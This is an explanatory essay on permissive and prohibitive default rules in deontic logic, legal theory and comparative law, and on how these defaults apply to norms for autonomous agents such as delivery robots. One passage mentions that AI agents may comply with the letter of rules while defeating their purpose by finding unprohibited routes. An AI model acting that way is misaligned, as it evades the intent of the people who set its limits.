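# Permissive defaults and prohibitions in machine-readable norms for autonomous agents

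## What is a permissive default?

A permissive default is a rule that permits any act the norms in force do not forbid. The opposite default forbids any act the norms do not permit. A body of norms, such as a criminal code, a hospital's data policy or a robot's instructions, always leaves some acts out, so anyone who applies it relies on one of these defaults to decide whether those acts are permitted, often without having chosen it.

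In law, the permissive default is a maxim about citizens' liberty. Logicians have long disagreed about what "permitted" means when nobody has given permission, and programmers now face the same problem when they write norms for autonomous agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A norm is a rule that makes an act obligatory, forbidden or permitted under stated conditions. "Visitors must sign in" expresses an obligation, "no smoking" a prohibition and "dogs welcome" a permission. Deontic logic, the logic of these notions, starts from the fact that one of them can be used to define the other two.

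Definitions of prohibition and permission usually start from obligation. An act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, permissible if there is no such obligation, and optional if there is no obligation either to do it or not to do it. With O for "it is obligatory that" and ¬ for "not", a prohibition of p is written O¬p and a permission of p is written ¬O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example of a borrowed car that has to be back by noon. Returning the car is obligatory, so keeping it is forbidden, while returning it with a full charge is optional. Every act is obligatory, optional or forbidden, and the permissible acts are the obligatory and optional ones.

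The scheme assumes that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. This assumption fails in real rulebooks when one norm requires an act that another forbids. The scheme also describes what ought to happen, which often differs from what does happen because people and machines can violate obligations.

If permission is defined as the absence of an obligation to refrain (¬O¬p), then any act that a written list of norms never mentions counts as permitted. This is a permissive default. Georg Henrik von Wright, the central early figure in modern deontic logic, accepted this definition in his first publications but later rejected it. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), he argued that nobody can list all conceivable acts, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. Nobody could get drunk before the discovery of alcohol, and a society without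 marriage has no adultery. At any moment, therefore, the lawgiver has considered some acts and not others, and calling an act "permitted" doesn't show whether it was considered.

Von Wright's solution was to distinguish two senses of "permission". An act is weakly permitted if the norms do not forbid it. It is strongly permitted if the norms explicitly permit it, or if its permission follows from an explicit one. Strong permission roughly means that an authority considered the act and decided to allow it. Weak permission requires no such decision, and von Wright did not count it as a norm. In a consistent body of norms, every strongly permitted act is also weakly permitted, but many acts are only weakly permitted.

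*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) includes the example of a building-site sign that reads "No admittance. Authorised personnel only". The sign forbids entry to people in general and permits it to some. An electrician with a pass has strong permission to enter, because a rule explicitly permits it. Someone watching the cranes from the pavement opposite has only weak permission if no rule covers watching cranes. If a guard challenges them both, the electrician can show the pass, whereas the onlooker can only ask which rule forbids watching. Formal logic also addresses what follows from explicit permissions and what they can override.

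### Norms in a form that a program can use

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, represent a norm as a record with three main entries: the context in which the norm is active, the behaviour it concerns, and an evaluation, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible. In their running example, a woman called Karli tells an agent, "You may share my prescriptions with my husband." The context is that a certain person is Karli's husband, the behaviour is that the agent reveals one of her prescriptions to that person, and the evaluation is "optional".

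The agent consults such records before it acts. In the design of Olson and colleagues, the agent first chooses a plan that fits the situation, then tries to prove from the norms it has received that the plan is permissible. It carries out the plan only if the proof succeeds. Norms in this design limit what the agent may do but don't motivate it to act. If Karli says that the agent must share her records with her children, the agent does not set out to share them; the instruction only permits a plan to share them if one comes up. Other designs give obligations more force. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), an obligation motivates the agent to perform an act, and a prohibition inhibits the agent from performing it.

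The same approach applies to ordinary office work. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes a prohibition on submitting code that leaks private data, and a permission for the team-lead agent to create new code branches. Whoever deploys such an agent must also decide how to implement a prohibition. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) distinguishes regimentation, which makes a violation impossible by construction, from enforcement, which detects violations and punishes them. The default therefore determines what the agent can do if norms are regimented, or what it can be penalized for afterwards if they are enforced.

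### Closing the list

Permissive closure is the rule that an act is permitted unless it can be shown to be forbidden, while prohibitive closure forbids any act that can't be shown to be permitted. Prohibitive closure is called "default deny" in policy engines, the software that checks requested actions against machine-readable norms. In moral philosophy, Gaus and Nichols (2017) use the terms "natural liberty" and "residual prohibition" for the two rules in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*. Both closures draw a conclusion from the failure to prove something, which allows a finite list of norms to give an answer about any act.

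In an invented example, a delivery robot has eight possible acts. Its norms forbid two, expressly permit two and do not mention the other four. Under a permissive default the robot may perform six of the acts, while under a prohibitive default it may perform only the two that are expressly permitted.

| Possible act | Norm in the list | Permissive closure | Prohibitive closure |
|---|---|---|---|
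| Drive on the pavement | Permission | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use the lift in a customer's building | Permission | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drive on the road | Prohibition | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Open a parcel | Prohibition | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Leave a parcel with a neighbour | None | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Photograph the doorstep as proof of delivery | None | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ask a passer-by to hold a door | None | Allowed | Forbidden |
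| Shelter from rain in a shop entrance | None | Allowed | Forbidden |
| **Acts allowed** | | **6** | **2** |

The two columns differ only in the default, yet the robot has three times as many options under the permissive one. The four unmentioned acts have little in common. A customer might welcome the photograph or find it intrusive, while hardly anyone would mind being asked to hold a door. A closure gives all four the same status because it depends only on the absence of a norm.

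The default also determines which norms have any effect. Deleting both permissions from the list would leave the robot with the same six acts under permissive closure, and deleting both prohibitions would leave it with the same two under prohibitive closure. (This changes when norms overlap, for instance if a permission to drive on the road at marked crossings makes an exception to the general prohibition.) The same applies to Karli's instruction, if her one sentence about her husband and her prescriptions is all the agent has heard from her. Olson and colleagues explain that under prohibitive closure the agent may tell her husband about the prescriptions and must keep all her other medical information to itself. Under permissive closure her sentence would change nothing, because the agent could already tell anyone anything.

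A body of norms can also have no closing rule. Von Wright called such a normative order open, and in it the robot's four unmentioned acts would have no normative status. This position is coherent, but a robot at a customer's door must still either leave the parcel with the neighbour or not. If its software does nothing when it finds no applicable norm, the result is prohibitive closure in practice, even if no one wrote that rule down.

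Prohibitive closure, the rule that "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", produces a contradiction if it covers refraining as well as doing. No norm permits the robot to leave a parcel with a neighbour or to refrain from doing so, so the rule would forbid both. Von Wright concluded that one can close an order in this direction only with a weaker principle, for example that any act whose doing is not permitted is forbidden, which leaves the agent free to refrain. Permissive closure needs no such restriction, since doing and refraining can both be permitted without contradiction. The weaker principle suits a robot waiting at a door better than one that has stopped halfway across a road, where staying still is dangerous.

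### The legal maxim and its reverse

Permissive closure has a familiar legal form: "everything which is not forbidden is allowed". The best-known English statement of this maxim and its reverse comes from the judge Sir John Laws, in a 1995 case about a county council in Somerset that had voted to end deer hunting on its land. *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action?* (Mortimer, 2012) quotes the passage. As a private person, Laws held, you "may do anything you choose which the law does not prohibit", and you do not have to find a legal justification first. For public bodies, he held the opposite: "action to be taken must be justified by positive law."

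A private landowner may ban hunting because he finds it repugnant, but under the reverse rule a public body may do so only if the law authorises it. In this case, Laws found that most of the councillors had voted for the ban for that reason, and that the statute under which the council managed its land did not authorise them to decide on that basis. *Council hunting ban was unlawful* (Magrath, 1995) reports that the Court of Appeal also held the ban unlawful, because the council had passed it on moral rather than administrative grounds. Other judges have rejected such a strict rule for some parts of government, and legal systems outside England have their own versions of the maxim.

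In law, the default can depend on who is acting. Olson and colleagues base it on the type of act. They consider prohibitive closure more reasonable for sensitive acts, such as sharing certain user information, and permissive closure more reasonable for simple ones, such as walking or sitting. The two criteria can lead to different defaults, for example when a public authority's robot does something trivial. Under both, however, the default is something people choose for a purpose. Von Wright similarly read the maxim as a permissive norm with unusually wide content, which a legal order may or may not include, and denied that it defines permission.

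### Fixed menus and new courses of action

For some programs the choice of default hardly matters. The designer of a ticket machine knows every action it can take, such as selling a ticket, cancelling a sale or giving change, and can write a norm for each one. Permissive and prohibitive defaults then give the same results. Some research on norms for software agents assumes a setting close to this. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* permits everything that is not explicitly prohibited, and assumes that the agent has complete knowledge of the available actions. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) adopts the same default for its examples of robots moving between offices. The permissive default is easy to defend in such a setting because a designer can inspect in advance everything it permits.

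When an agent can work out new courses of action, the set of acts open to it is not fixed. Suppose that the delivery robot learns to board a bus, to summon a lift by messaging the building's control system, and to pay another robot to take over a parcel, while its norms stay the same. Under permissive closure, the number of allowed acts rises from six to nine, though nobody has judged the three new ones. Under prohibitive closure, the number stays at two, and the robot cannot use any of its new abilities, even the harmless ones, until somebody writes a permission. Gaus and Nichols count this against prohibitive closure in human morality, arguing that open societies constantly produce novel circumstances and that natural liberty is well suited to exploring them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) lists adaptation to previously unseen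 contexts as an open challenge for AI agents.

The default matters more for an inventive agent for another reason. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems might learn to comply with the wording of legal rules while violating their purpose. An agent that finds some routes to its goal prohibited will tend to come up with routes that the prohibitions do not describe. The robot that may not drive on the road looks for another way across town, and a few of the ways it finds may be just what whoever wrote the prohibition wanted to prevent. The unmentioned acts that such an agent performs are therefore more likely than most unmentioned acts to be close to something the norms forbid.

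## Does the law permit whatever it does not forbid?

In the Somerset hunting case, Mr Justice Laws treated the citizen's freedom to do whatever the law does not prohibit as settled. Legal theorists disagree about where that freedom comes from. Some think it follows from the meaning of "permitted", in which case every legal system has it and none can have gaps. Others think it is a rule that a legal system contains only if a legislature enacted it or courts follow it. A programmer who turns a statute into machine-readable norms may want to add permissive closure, which permits whatever the statute does not prohibit. The first view allows this for any statute, while the second requires the programmer to find the rule in the law first.

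### Kelsen's case against gaps

The Austrian jurist and philosopher Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) denied that the law has gaps. He wanted a "pure" theory of law, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains as one that would not reduce law to politics, morality, or natural or social science. A legal order without gaps suits that aim, because a judge would never have to look outside the law for an answer.

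According to Sucar's *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho*, Kelsen defended this view in two ways. In the early editions of his *Pure Theory of Law*, he relied on the maxim itself. If everything that is not prohibited is permitted, then some norm applies to every case. In the last edition, he turned to what courts do. He argued that if a plaintiff sues someone for failing to do something that no general norm required, the court can still apply the law by dismissing the claim, since the defendant's conduct was not forbidden and was in that sense permitted.

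Everyday practice seems to support him. A man who sues his neighbour for painting a fence green, and who can't cite any rule about fences, will normally lose, and nobody will say the court was unable to decide. But courts would decide cases even if the law had gaps. Vergara (2015), in *Ciencia jurídica y sistemas normativos*, sets out an explanation by the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. Judges must decide every case within their jurisdiction, give reasons, and base those reasons on the law in force. These duties make the law look complete. When the law provides no clear solution, judges tend to write arguments that hide the fact that their decision does not strictly follow from it.

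### Two readings of "permitted"

Alchourrón and Bulygin made their main reply to Kelsen in *Normative Systems* (1971), arguing that the maxim "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" is ambiguous. They start from the difference between a norm and a statement about norms. A hotel notice reading "smoking is forbidden" expresses a norm. A guest who tells another "the hotel forbids smoking" is describing the hotel's norms, and may be right or wrong.

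On a hotel notice, "forbidden" and "not permitted" mean the same thing. In a description of the hotel's rules, they can differ. "The hotel's rules do not permit smoking" may mean that the rules include a norm against smoking, or only that they include no norm allowing it, which would be true even if the rules never mentioned smoking.

The maxim is a description too, since it is a claim about what legal systems contain. For a legal system α and an act p, Sucar gives the two readings that Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguished, which in simplified form are:

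- **Weak reading:** if no prohibition of p follows from α, then no prohibition of p follows from α.
- **Strong reading:** if no prohibition of p follows from α, then a permission of p follows from α.

The weak reading uses "permitted" to mean "not forbidden" (weak permission). This makes it a tautology, true of every legal system, even one with no norms. It therefore can't rule out gaps, and any act that falls into a gap is weakly permitted. The strong reading would rule out gaps, but the lack of a norm forbidding an act doesn't prove that another norm permits it. The strong reading holds only in a system whose norms already cover every act, for instance because they include a closing rule, so using it to prove that all legal systems are closed assumes the conclusion.

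Alchourrón and Bulygin concluded that Kelsen had begun with the strong reading and later retreated to the weak one. They argued that he could keep denying that the law had gaps only because he had changed the meaning of "gap" from a case to which no norm applied to a case in which a court could not apply the legal order at all. Their distinction also addressed a worry of von Wright's, who had stopped defining permission as the absence of prohibition partly because he thought the definition would close every normative order. On their analysis, the definition can be kept because it concerns the content of norms and does not determine which norms a system contains.

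Sucar interprets the later Kelsen more generously, as relying on a rule that judges must dismiss any claim that no general norm supports. This is what the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a "secondary" rule, a rule about making, changing or applying other rules, as opposed to a primary rule, which imposes duties on people in general. On this interpretation, Kelsen's argument has real content but no longer applies to every legal system. Kelsen was a legal positivist, so he held that law depends on social facts such as enactment and custom. A judge's duty to dismiss unsupported claims must then also depend on such facts, and they may be absent in some legal systems.

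*Mind the (Legal) Gap* reports that Ruiz Manero and Bayón have since defended the completeness of law by arguing that the norms of adjudication, which tell judges how to decide, are always complete. If they are right, a judge always has a legally correct decision to make, but this does not show that the law permitted the defendant's act when he did it.

### Eight cases about a piece of land

Alchourrón and Bulygin also defined a gap exactly, which makes it possible to search for gaps systematically. If a lawmaker treats n properties of a situation as relevant, and each is either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible cases. A gap is a case for which the law provides no solution, and the law is complete for these cases if it has no gaps. A full solution must settle both whether the act is permitted and whether refraining from it is permitted. For example, a norm that merely permits someone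 to hand back a piece of land does not settle whether he may keep it.

Their best-known example concerns land that someone has transferred without being its owner. The true owner wants it back from the third party who now holds it. Three properties matter: whether the person who transferred the land acted in good faith, whether the third party did, and whether the third party paid. Good faith here means roughly an honest belief that the transfer was rightful. Alchourrón and Bulygin used this method to look for gaps in Argentina's civil code. A shorter, invented code with two articles is enough to show how it works:

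1. A buyer in good faith must return the land if the seller acted in bad faith.
2. Anyone who received the land as a gift must return it.

| Transferor | Third party | Paid? | Invented code | Permissive closure | Prohibitive closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Good faith | Yes | **No solution** | May keep | Must return |
| Bad faith | Good faith | Yes | Must return | Must return | Must return |
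| Good faith | Bad faith | Yes | **No solution** | May keep | Must return |
| Bad faith | Bad faith | Yes | **No solution** | May keep | Must return |
| Good faith | Good faith | No | Must return | Must return | Must return |
| Bad faith | Good faith | No | Must return | Must return | Must return |
| Good faith | Bad faith | No | Must return | Must return | Must return |
| Bad faith | Bad faith | No | Must return | Must return | Must return |

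The two articles solve five cases and leave three open. Permissive closure gives an odd result in these three. A buyer who knew the seller was a fraud may keep the land, while a buyer whom the seller deceived has to return it. Prohibitive closure avoids this by making everyone return the land, including a buyer who made an honest mistake and paid an honest seller. Many lawyers would want to treat that buyer differently from the dishonest ones. Neither closure can do so, because each gives the same answer in every case the code leaves open.

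Filling the three blanks would make the code complete for these eight cases, but not closed. In Sucar's account, a closed code settles every act in every possible case. The table would still not cover a third party who rented the land instead of buying it. If the third party bought the land and built a house on it, the code would apply but ignore the house. Alchourrón and Bulygin called this second problem an axiological gap. The law provides a solution, but critics find it inadequate because the lawmaker overlooked a distinction that should have mattered. Neither closure helps here, since a norm already covers the case.

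### Raz and the sources of gaps

In "Legal Reasons, Sources and Gaps", a chapter of *The Authority of Law* (1979), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepted that the law has gaps but denied that silence produces them. Where the law is silent, he thought, closure rules prevent a gap, and these rules are "analytic truths rather than positive legal rules". He thought gaps arise where the law is vague, as general words are in cases their authors did not consider, and where legal reasons conflict and neither side prevails. *Raz on Gaps* discusses a third source, the law's appeals to moral considerations. If Raz is right about this source, judges have discretion whenever the law refers to what is moral.

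Raz's argument relies on the idea of a conclusive legal reason, one that settles what the law requires. If the law gives someone no conclusive reason to do an act, he may omit it. Such a reason either exists or doesn't, so there is always an answer to whether he may omit the act. In one of Raz's examples, a person claims a right to a service from someone else. No law gives him that right, so he doesn't have it, and the court should decide for the other party.

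Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, objects that a statement that is true whatever the law contains cannot decide a case. There may be no conclusive reason for or against an act because the legal reasons balance, or because the law doesn't regulate the act. Raz describes the balanced case and treats the unregulated one the same way, but Navarro finds no argument for doing so. He adds that if judges have a duty to reject claims in unregulated cases, that duty must come from a legal source, since the meaning of "permitted" can't create it.

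The land dispute supports Navarro. In Raz's example only one party claims a right, so it seems natural that he should lose if no law grants it. In the land dispute, both the owner and the buyer claim the land. No article of the invented code entitles the owner to recover it from a dishonest buyer, and none entitles the buyer to keep it, so whichever party the court requires to cite an article loses. The closure rule gives an answer only after someone has decided which party that is.

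### Analogy and the argument from the contrary

When the law is silent, courts often don't apply a default, and some codes require them to do something else. Vergara cites the Italian civil code of 1865, which required a judge who found no provision for a case to reason by analogy and, if that failed, to turn to the general principles of law. The Austrian code was similar but referred to principles of natural law. Vergara regards the appeal to general principles as legal only in form, because the judge ultimately supplies the principle.

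When a norm does not cover a case, a judge can reason by analogy and extend the norm to it because it resembles the covered cases in the relevant respect. The judge can instead argue from the contrary (*a contrario*), treat the norm's limits as deliberate, and decide the case the opposite way.

The first article of the invented code requires a good-faith buyer to return land bought from a bad-faith seller. Suppose that the buyer acted in bad faith too. By analogy he must return the land, and the case for this is even stronger than the one in the article, since he deserves less protection than an innocent buyer. One could argue from the contrary that he may keep it, because the article covers only good-faith buyers, but analogy gives the sensible answer here. Now suppose that both buyer and seller acted in good faith. An analogy is still possible, since the owner has again lost the land without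 agreeing to it. But the argument from the contrary is more persuasive than before, because the article makes the duty depend on the seller's bad faith, perhaps to spare buyers when the seller was honest.

In these examples the argument from the contrary gives the same result as permissive closure, but only because it starts from a norm that imposes a duty. When it starts from a permission, it gives the opposite result. In the example from Olson and colleagues, Karli told her agent that it may share her prescriptions with her husband. Under the argument from the contrary, the agent may not share them with her brother. An argument by analogy might allow it, if her brother also looks after her. So a programmer can't reproduce either form of argument by choosing a default.

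Logic does not settle which argument to use. "If the seller acted in bad faith, the buyer must return the land" does not imply that the buyer may keep it otherwise, unless "if" means "only if". It also does not imply that the buyer must return it in similar cases. A judge has to decide why the lawmaker included the condition, and judges may reasonably disagree about that.

### No punishment without law

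Criminal law in many countries does have a closure rule, *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law"), often paired with the principle of no punishment without law. A court may convict someone only of an offence that the law had already defined when he acted. If no offence covers his conduct, the court must acquit him and may not fill the gap by analogy with a similar crime. Navarro gives this as an example of a closure rule that rests on a legal source, which he finds missing from Raz's account.

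Navarro also points out that other branches of law do not restrict judges in the same way, and quotes the legal theorist Arend Soeteman on the reason. In a civil case, one party's right always implies the other party's wrong, so leaving the defendant free leaves the plaintiff without a remedy. There is therefore no reason to assume that a judge must refuse compensation for every harmful act that the law did not specifically forbid in advance.

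Suppose a company's drone hovers outside a bedroom window in a country whose criminal code contains no offence that fits. The criminal court must acquit the operator, but a civil court might still order the company to pay compensation, perhaps by analogy with older cases about people who peer through windows. The operator's act would then be unlawful even though it cannot be punished, because "no punishment without law" limits what the state may do to him but does not give him permission to hover.

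A country can also enact a much wider closing rule. Navarro's example is Article 19 of Argentina's constitution, which he describes as explicitly permitting everything that is not expressly prohibited. Alchourrón and Bulygin could still look for gaps in Argentina's civil code because, as Vergara explains, their method lets the jurist choose which texts to analyse, whether a few articles of a code, a whole statute or all the laws on a subject. A gap in a few articles may disappear once the constitution is included. Even then, it is not obvious how a general liberty would settle the land dispute, in which any freedom for the buyer disadvantages the owner. International courts have had to ask whether any comparable rule applies between states.

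### What a programmer may infer from silence

Suppose a programmer encodes the two articles about land, and a policy engine finds no norm that forbids a particular buyer to keep the land. This shows only that the two articles, as encoded, do not forbid it on the facts supplied. To conclude that the law permits it, the programmer needs a closing rule with a legal source that covers this branch of law and this kind of actor. Criminal law often supplies one. A private citizen may have one against the state, while an English public body faces the reverse rule that Laws described.

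The engine may also fail to find a prohibition even though the law is not silent. The relevant prohibition may be in a statute that nobody encoded. A fact may be missing, such as whether the seller acted in good faith. Alchourrón and Bulygin called this a gap of knowledge. Or the facts may be known, but "good faith" may be too vague to settle whether they qualify, which they called a gap of recognition. An engine that applies permissive closure whenever it fails to prove a prohibition will return "allowed" in all these cases, whereas a lawyer would find the statute, ask about the seller or interpret the term.

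It therefore makes sense to encode a closing rule as a separate norm, with its source and scope, and to record "no norm found" separately from "permitted". A programmer can also find many gaps before the system runs by listing the cases as Alchourrón and Bulygin did. Three properties give eight cases, which a person can check by hand, and ten give 1,024, which a program can check easily. A lawyer can then decide the blank cases one by one, and may treat a dishonest buyer differently from an honest one. But the list covers only the acts and properties the programmer thought to include.

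## How does the default differ between legal systems and cultures?

In every country, the default depends on who acts, the field of law, and the kind of act. The same legal system may let a shopkeeper do whatever the law does not forbid, but require a tax inspector to point to a statute before acting and the shopkeeper to have a legal ground before storing a customer's address.

### Public bodies in England

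In 1978 James Malone, an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned that the police had a record of one of his telephone calls, intercepted under a warrant signed by the Home Secretary. Malone sued, arguing among other things that neither statute nor common law gave anyone the power to tap telephones.

In *Malone v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis (No 2)* (1979), Sir Robert Megarry dismissed Malone's claim that tapping his phone was unlawful because he found no law that the tapping had broken. Post Office staff did the tapping on their own premises, so nobody had trespassed. Malone did not own the words he spoke into the line, and English law recognised no general right of privacy. Tapping therefore needed no legal authority, and Megarry wrote that it could be done "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful".

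Megarry took no pride in the result. He thought that a court could extend existing principles but could not create an altogether new right, and he wrote that telephone tapping "cries out for legislation". A few weeks later, an MP pointed out in Parliament that, as a result, the police did not have to ask for a warrant at all (Hansard, 1979). Officials had introduced the warrants as policy in 1937 and could abandon them in the same way.

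Malone then took the case to Strasbourg, where the European Court of Human Rights started from the opposite default in *Case of Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984). Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids public authorities to interfere with private life unless the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary for certain purposes. The court accepted that the tapping was lawful in England, but Article 8 also required the law to show with reasonable clarity when and how officials could tap a telephone, and English law was too obscure to do so. The wiretap was therefore lawful under permissive closure but violated Article 8, whose prohibitive rule applied because the tapping affected a protected right.

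Megarry's rule has survived for acts that infringe nobody's legal rights. Mortimer lists several such acts from England and New Zealand. For example, police officers may collect belongings from a crashed car for safekeeping, and the English Department of Health needed no statute to keep a list that childcare employers consulted before hiring. A person on that list could lose a job because of it, which shows how narrow "legal rights" can be. New Zealand's Chief Justice, Sian Elias, rejected this approach in 2011, holding that officials must point to lawful authority for everything they do, except matters within the Crown's traditional powers or purely incidental to other powers. Mortimer sides with Megarry, partly because he thinks government could not function effectively under Elias's rule.

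The UK Supreme Court left the question open in a 2013 case about colleges that sponsor foreign students, because it found the necessary authority in the immigration statute. Lord Sumption, with three other judges, recognised that government has some administrative powers that come from neither statute nor the royal prerogative. He doubted that government resembles a private person when it does more than sign contracts or hire staff. Lord Carnwath did not accept such powers. Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the “third source” of governmental authority* (2013) criticises Lord Sumption's reasoning but defends the powers, provided that they never override an existing law or legal right and do not apply where a statute already covers the subject.

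By contrast, a body created by statute has only the powers that statute gives it. Somerset's council was such a body when it banned hunting. Parliament changed this default for English councils in the Localism Act 2011, which gave them a general power to do what individuals may do, subject to limits in other statutes. Because of those limits, the Act would not necessarily have made the hunting ban lawful, but a programmer who encoded the strict rule as it stood in 1995 would now be applying the wrong default to much of councils' work.

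### Constitutions that state a default

Article 2 of the Czech constitution contains both defaults in adjacent paragraphs. In the translation the Constitute Project published as *Czech Republic 1993 (rev. 2013)* (1993), the state may assert its authority "only in cases, within the bounds, and in the manner provided for by law", while citizens "may do that which is not prohibited by law". The second paragraph adds that only the law can compel anyone to act. This limit and the permission before it together meet Alchourrón and Bulygin's test for a full solution, since they settle whether people may refrain from an act as well as whether they may do it.

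The first half of the liberty clause covers only citizens, so a literal encoding would not permit a foreign visitor to do acts the law doesn't mention, though nobody could compel her to do them either. The *Charter of Fundamental Rights and Basic Freedoms*, which dates from the Czech and Slovak federation, closes this gap because its version of the clause covers everyone. The Charter, as published by Legislationline, also confines state authority to the bounds of the law.

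German law reached a similar result by interpretation. Article 2(1) of the constitution protects "free development of his personality" within the limits of other people's rights, the constitutional order and the moral law (English text in the FRA's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*). In the case of Wilhelm Elfes, a politician whom the authorities had refused a new passport, the Federal Constitutional Court held that this protects more than choices that matter to a person's character, such as whom to marry. The court's headnotes derive the freedom to leave the country from a "general freedom of action" under Article 2(1) (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 1957).

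Elfes lost because the court read "constitutional order" to mean any law compatible with the constitution, including the passport law. But the court also held that anyone may challenge a law that restricts this general freedom by arguing that it is not part of that order. In 1989 a horse rider relied on the same article to contest a rule about which forest tracks he could use. The court dismissed his complaint but confirmed that the article protects freedom of action "in a comprehensive sense", according to a translation from the University of Texas School of Law. One judge, Dieter Grimm, dissented from this broad reading and thought riding in the woods was too trivial for a constitutional right.

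The German right goes further than permissive closure because it also lets a person question whether a prohibition is valid. A program that stops when it finds a matching prohibition does not check whether that prohibition is valid.

China has an official formula that resembles the Czech article. At a press conference in March 2014, Premier Li Keqiang said that market participants should be free to do whatever the law does not forbid, and that government departments should do nothing the law does not authorise. Since 2018 a national "negative list" has applied the first half of this formula to investment. Businesses may enter any sector not on the list, while listed sectors are closed or need approval. However, the formula is a statement of policy, and Chinese courts do not strike down statutes for violating the constitution, so a rider in China could not bring the German rider's complaint.

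### Forbidden until approved

People in Germany have a general freedom of action, but they need a permit before starting any of thousands of activities. For these, the legislature forbids a whole class of acts and authorises an official to lift the prohibition case by case. German lawyers call this a prohibition subject to permission (*Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*).

A prohibition that an authority can lift may be preventive or repressive. Building permits belong to the preventive version, in which the legislature does not object to houses but wants the plans checked before construction begins. An applicant who meets the conditions has a right to the permit. In the repressive version, the legislature objects to the activity itself, and the authority may grant an exemption at its discretion. A policy engine that checks only for a permit would return "deny" in both cases, even though only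 the preventive version entitles a qualified applicant to approval.

A country can set different defaults within one field, as Germany does for trades. Gutach's *Prohibition of business due to unreliability*, a notice from a small German municipality, begins with the rule that any person or company is free to carry out a trade. If the owner proves unreliable, the authorities revoke the licence in trades that need one and prohibit the business in trades that do not. IHK Frankfurt am Main's *Authorization*, a list of regulated activities, includes an intermediate case, laying cables above ground, which only requires notifying the chamber of craft. A default for German trades therefore needs at least three values: start freely, notify, and wait for approval.

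European data protection law applies a prohibitive default to private persons across a whole field. Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the processing of personal data lawful only if at least one of six grounds applies:

- the person has consented;
- a contract with the person requires it;
- a legal obligation requires it;
- it protects someone's vital interests;
- it serves a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority;
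- it serves a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh.

A company therefore needs a legal ground to keep a list of its customers, although it can paint its vans any colour without giving a reason. The last ground is broad enough to make the default less strict than it looks, but the company must weigh the competing interests and be able to defend its decision. Public authorities cannot use that ground for their official tasks. Purely personal or household activity falls outside the regulation, so a private address book needs no ground. Even within this one field, the default depends on who holds the data and for what purpose.

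### Ordinary life and worship in Islamic law

Classical Islamic jurisprudence divides acts into five categories: obligatory, recommended, neutral, disliked and forbidden. The neutral category (*mubah*) resembles "optional" in deontic logic, except that it excludes acts that are recommended or disliked. Jurists regarded classifying an act as neutral as a deliberate judgement, so the category is closer to strong permission than to the absence of a rule.

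For acts that the sources of Islamic law do not mention, many jurists follow the maxim that things are permissible by default. They cite Quran 2:29, according to which God created everything on earth for human beings. A Muslim who comes across an unfamiliar fruit may eat it unless there is evidence against doing so, such as evidence that the fruit is harmful.

The presumption is reversed for acts of worship, which are forbidden unless revelation prescribes them. A believer may not add a sixth daily prayer on the ground that no text forbids one. Jurists cite a saying of the Prophet that rejects whatever people introduce into the religion that does not belong to it. The presumptions differ because food and trade serve needs that people can judge for themselves, whereas a rite is valid only if it is what God asked for.

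Under the two presumptions, an act's default status depends on how it is classified. When mosques began to use loudspeakers for the call to prayer, a jurist could classify the loudspeaker as equipment, which is presumptively allowed, or as a change to the rite, which is not. Not all jurists accepted the general presumption of permissibility. In an old debate about acts on which revelation is silent, some held that such acts were forbidden and others that they had no status at all. The view that they had no status matches von Wright's open normative order, which has no closing rule.

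### States under international law

International law has no legislature to close its gaps, so states have argued over the default in court. In August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey had to show a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction, while Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as no rule prohibited it.

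In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, split six to six, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed", the majority wrote. Lawyers have since used the term *Lotus* principle for this permissive default, under which states may do whatever international law does not prohibit.

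The same judgment, though it is the most famous statement of the permissive default, also contains a prohibitive one that people quote less often. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer in a Turkish court once he had arrived, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to fetch him.

As in the land dispute between the owner and the buyer, giving one side a freedom meant denying the other side's claim. If Turkey could try the officer, France lost its claim that only French courts could do so. States later settled the matter in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows only the state whose flag the ship flies or the officer's own state to prosecute after a collision on the high seas.

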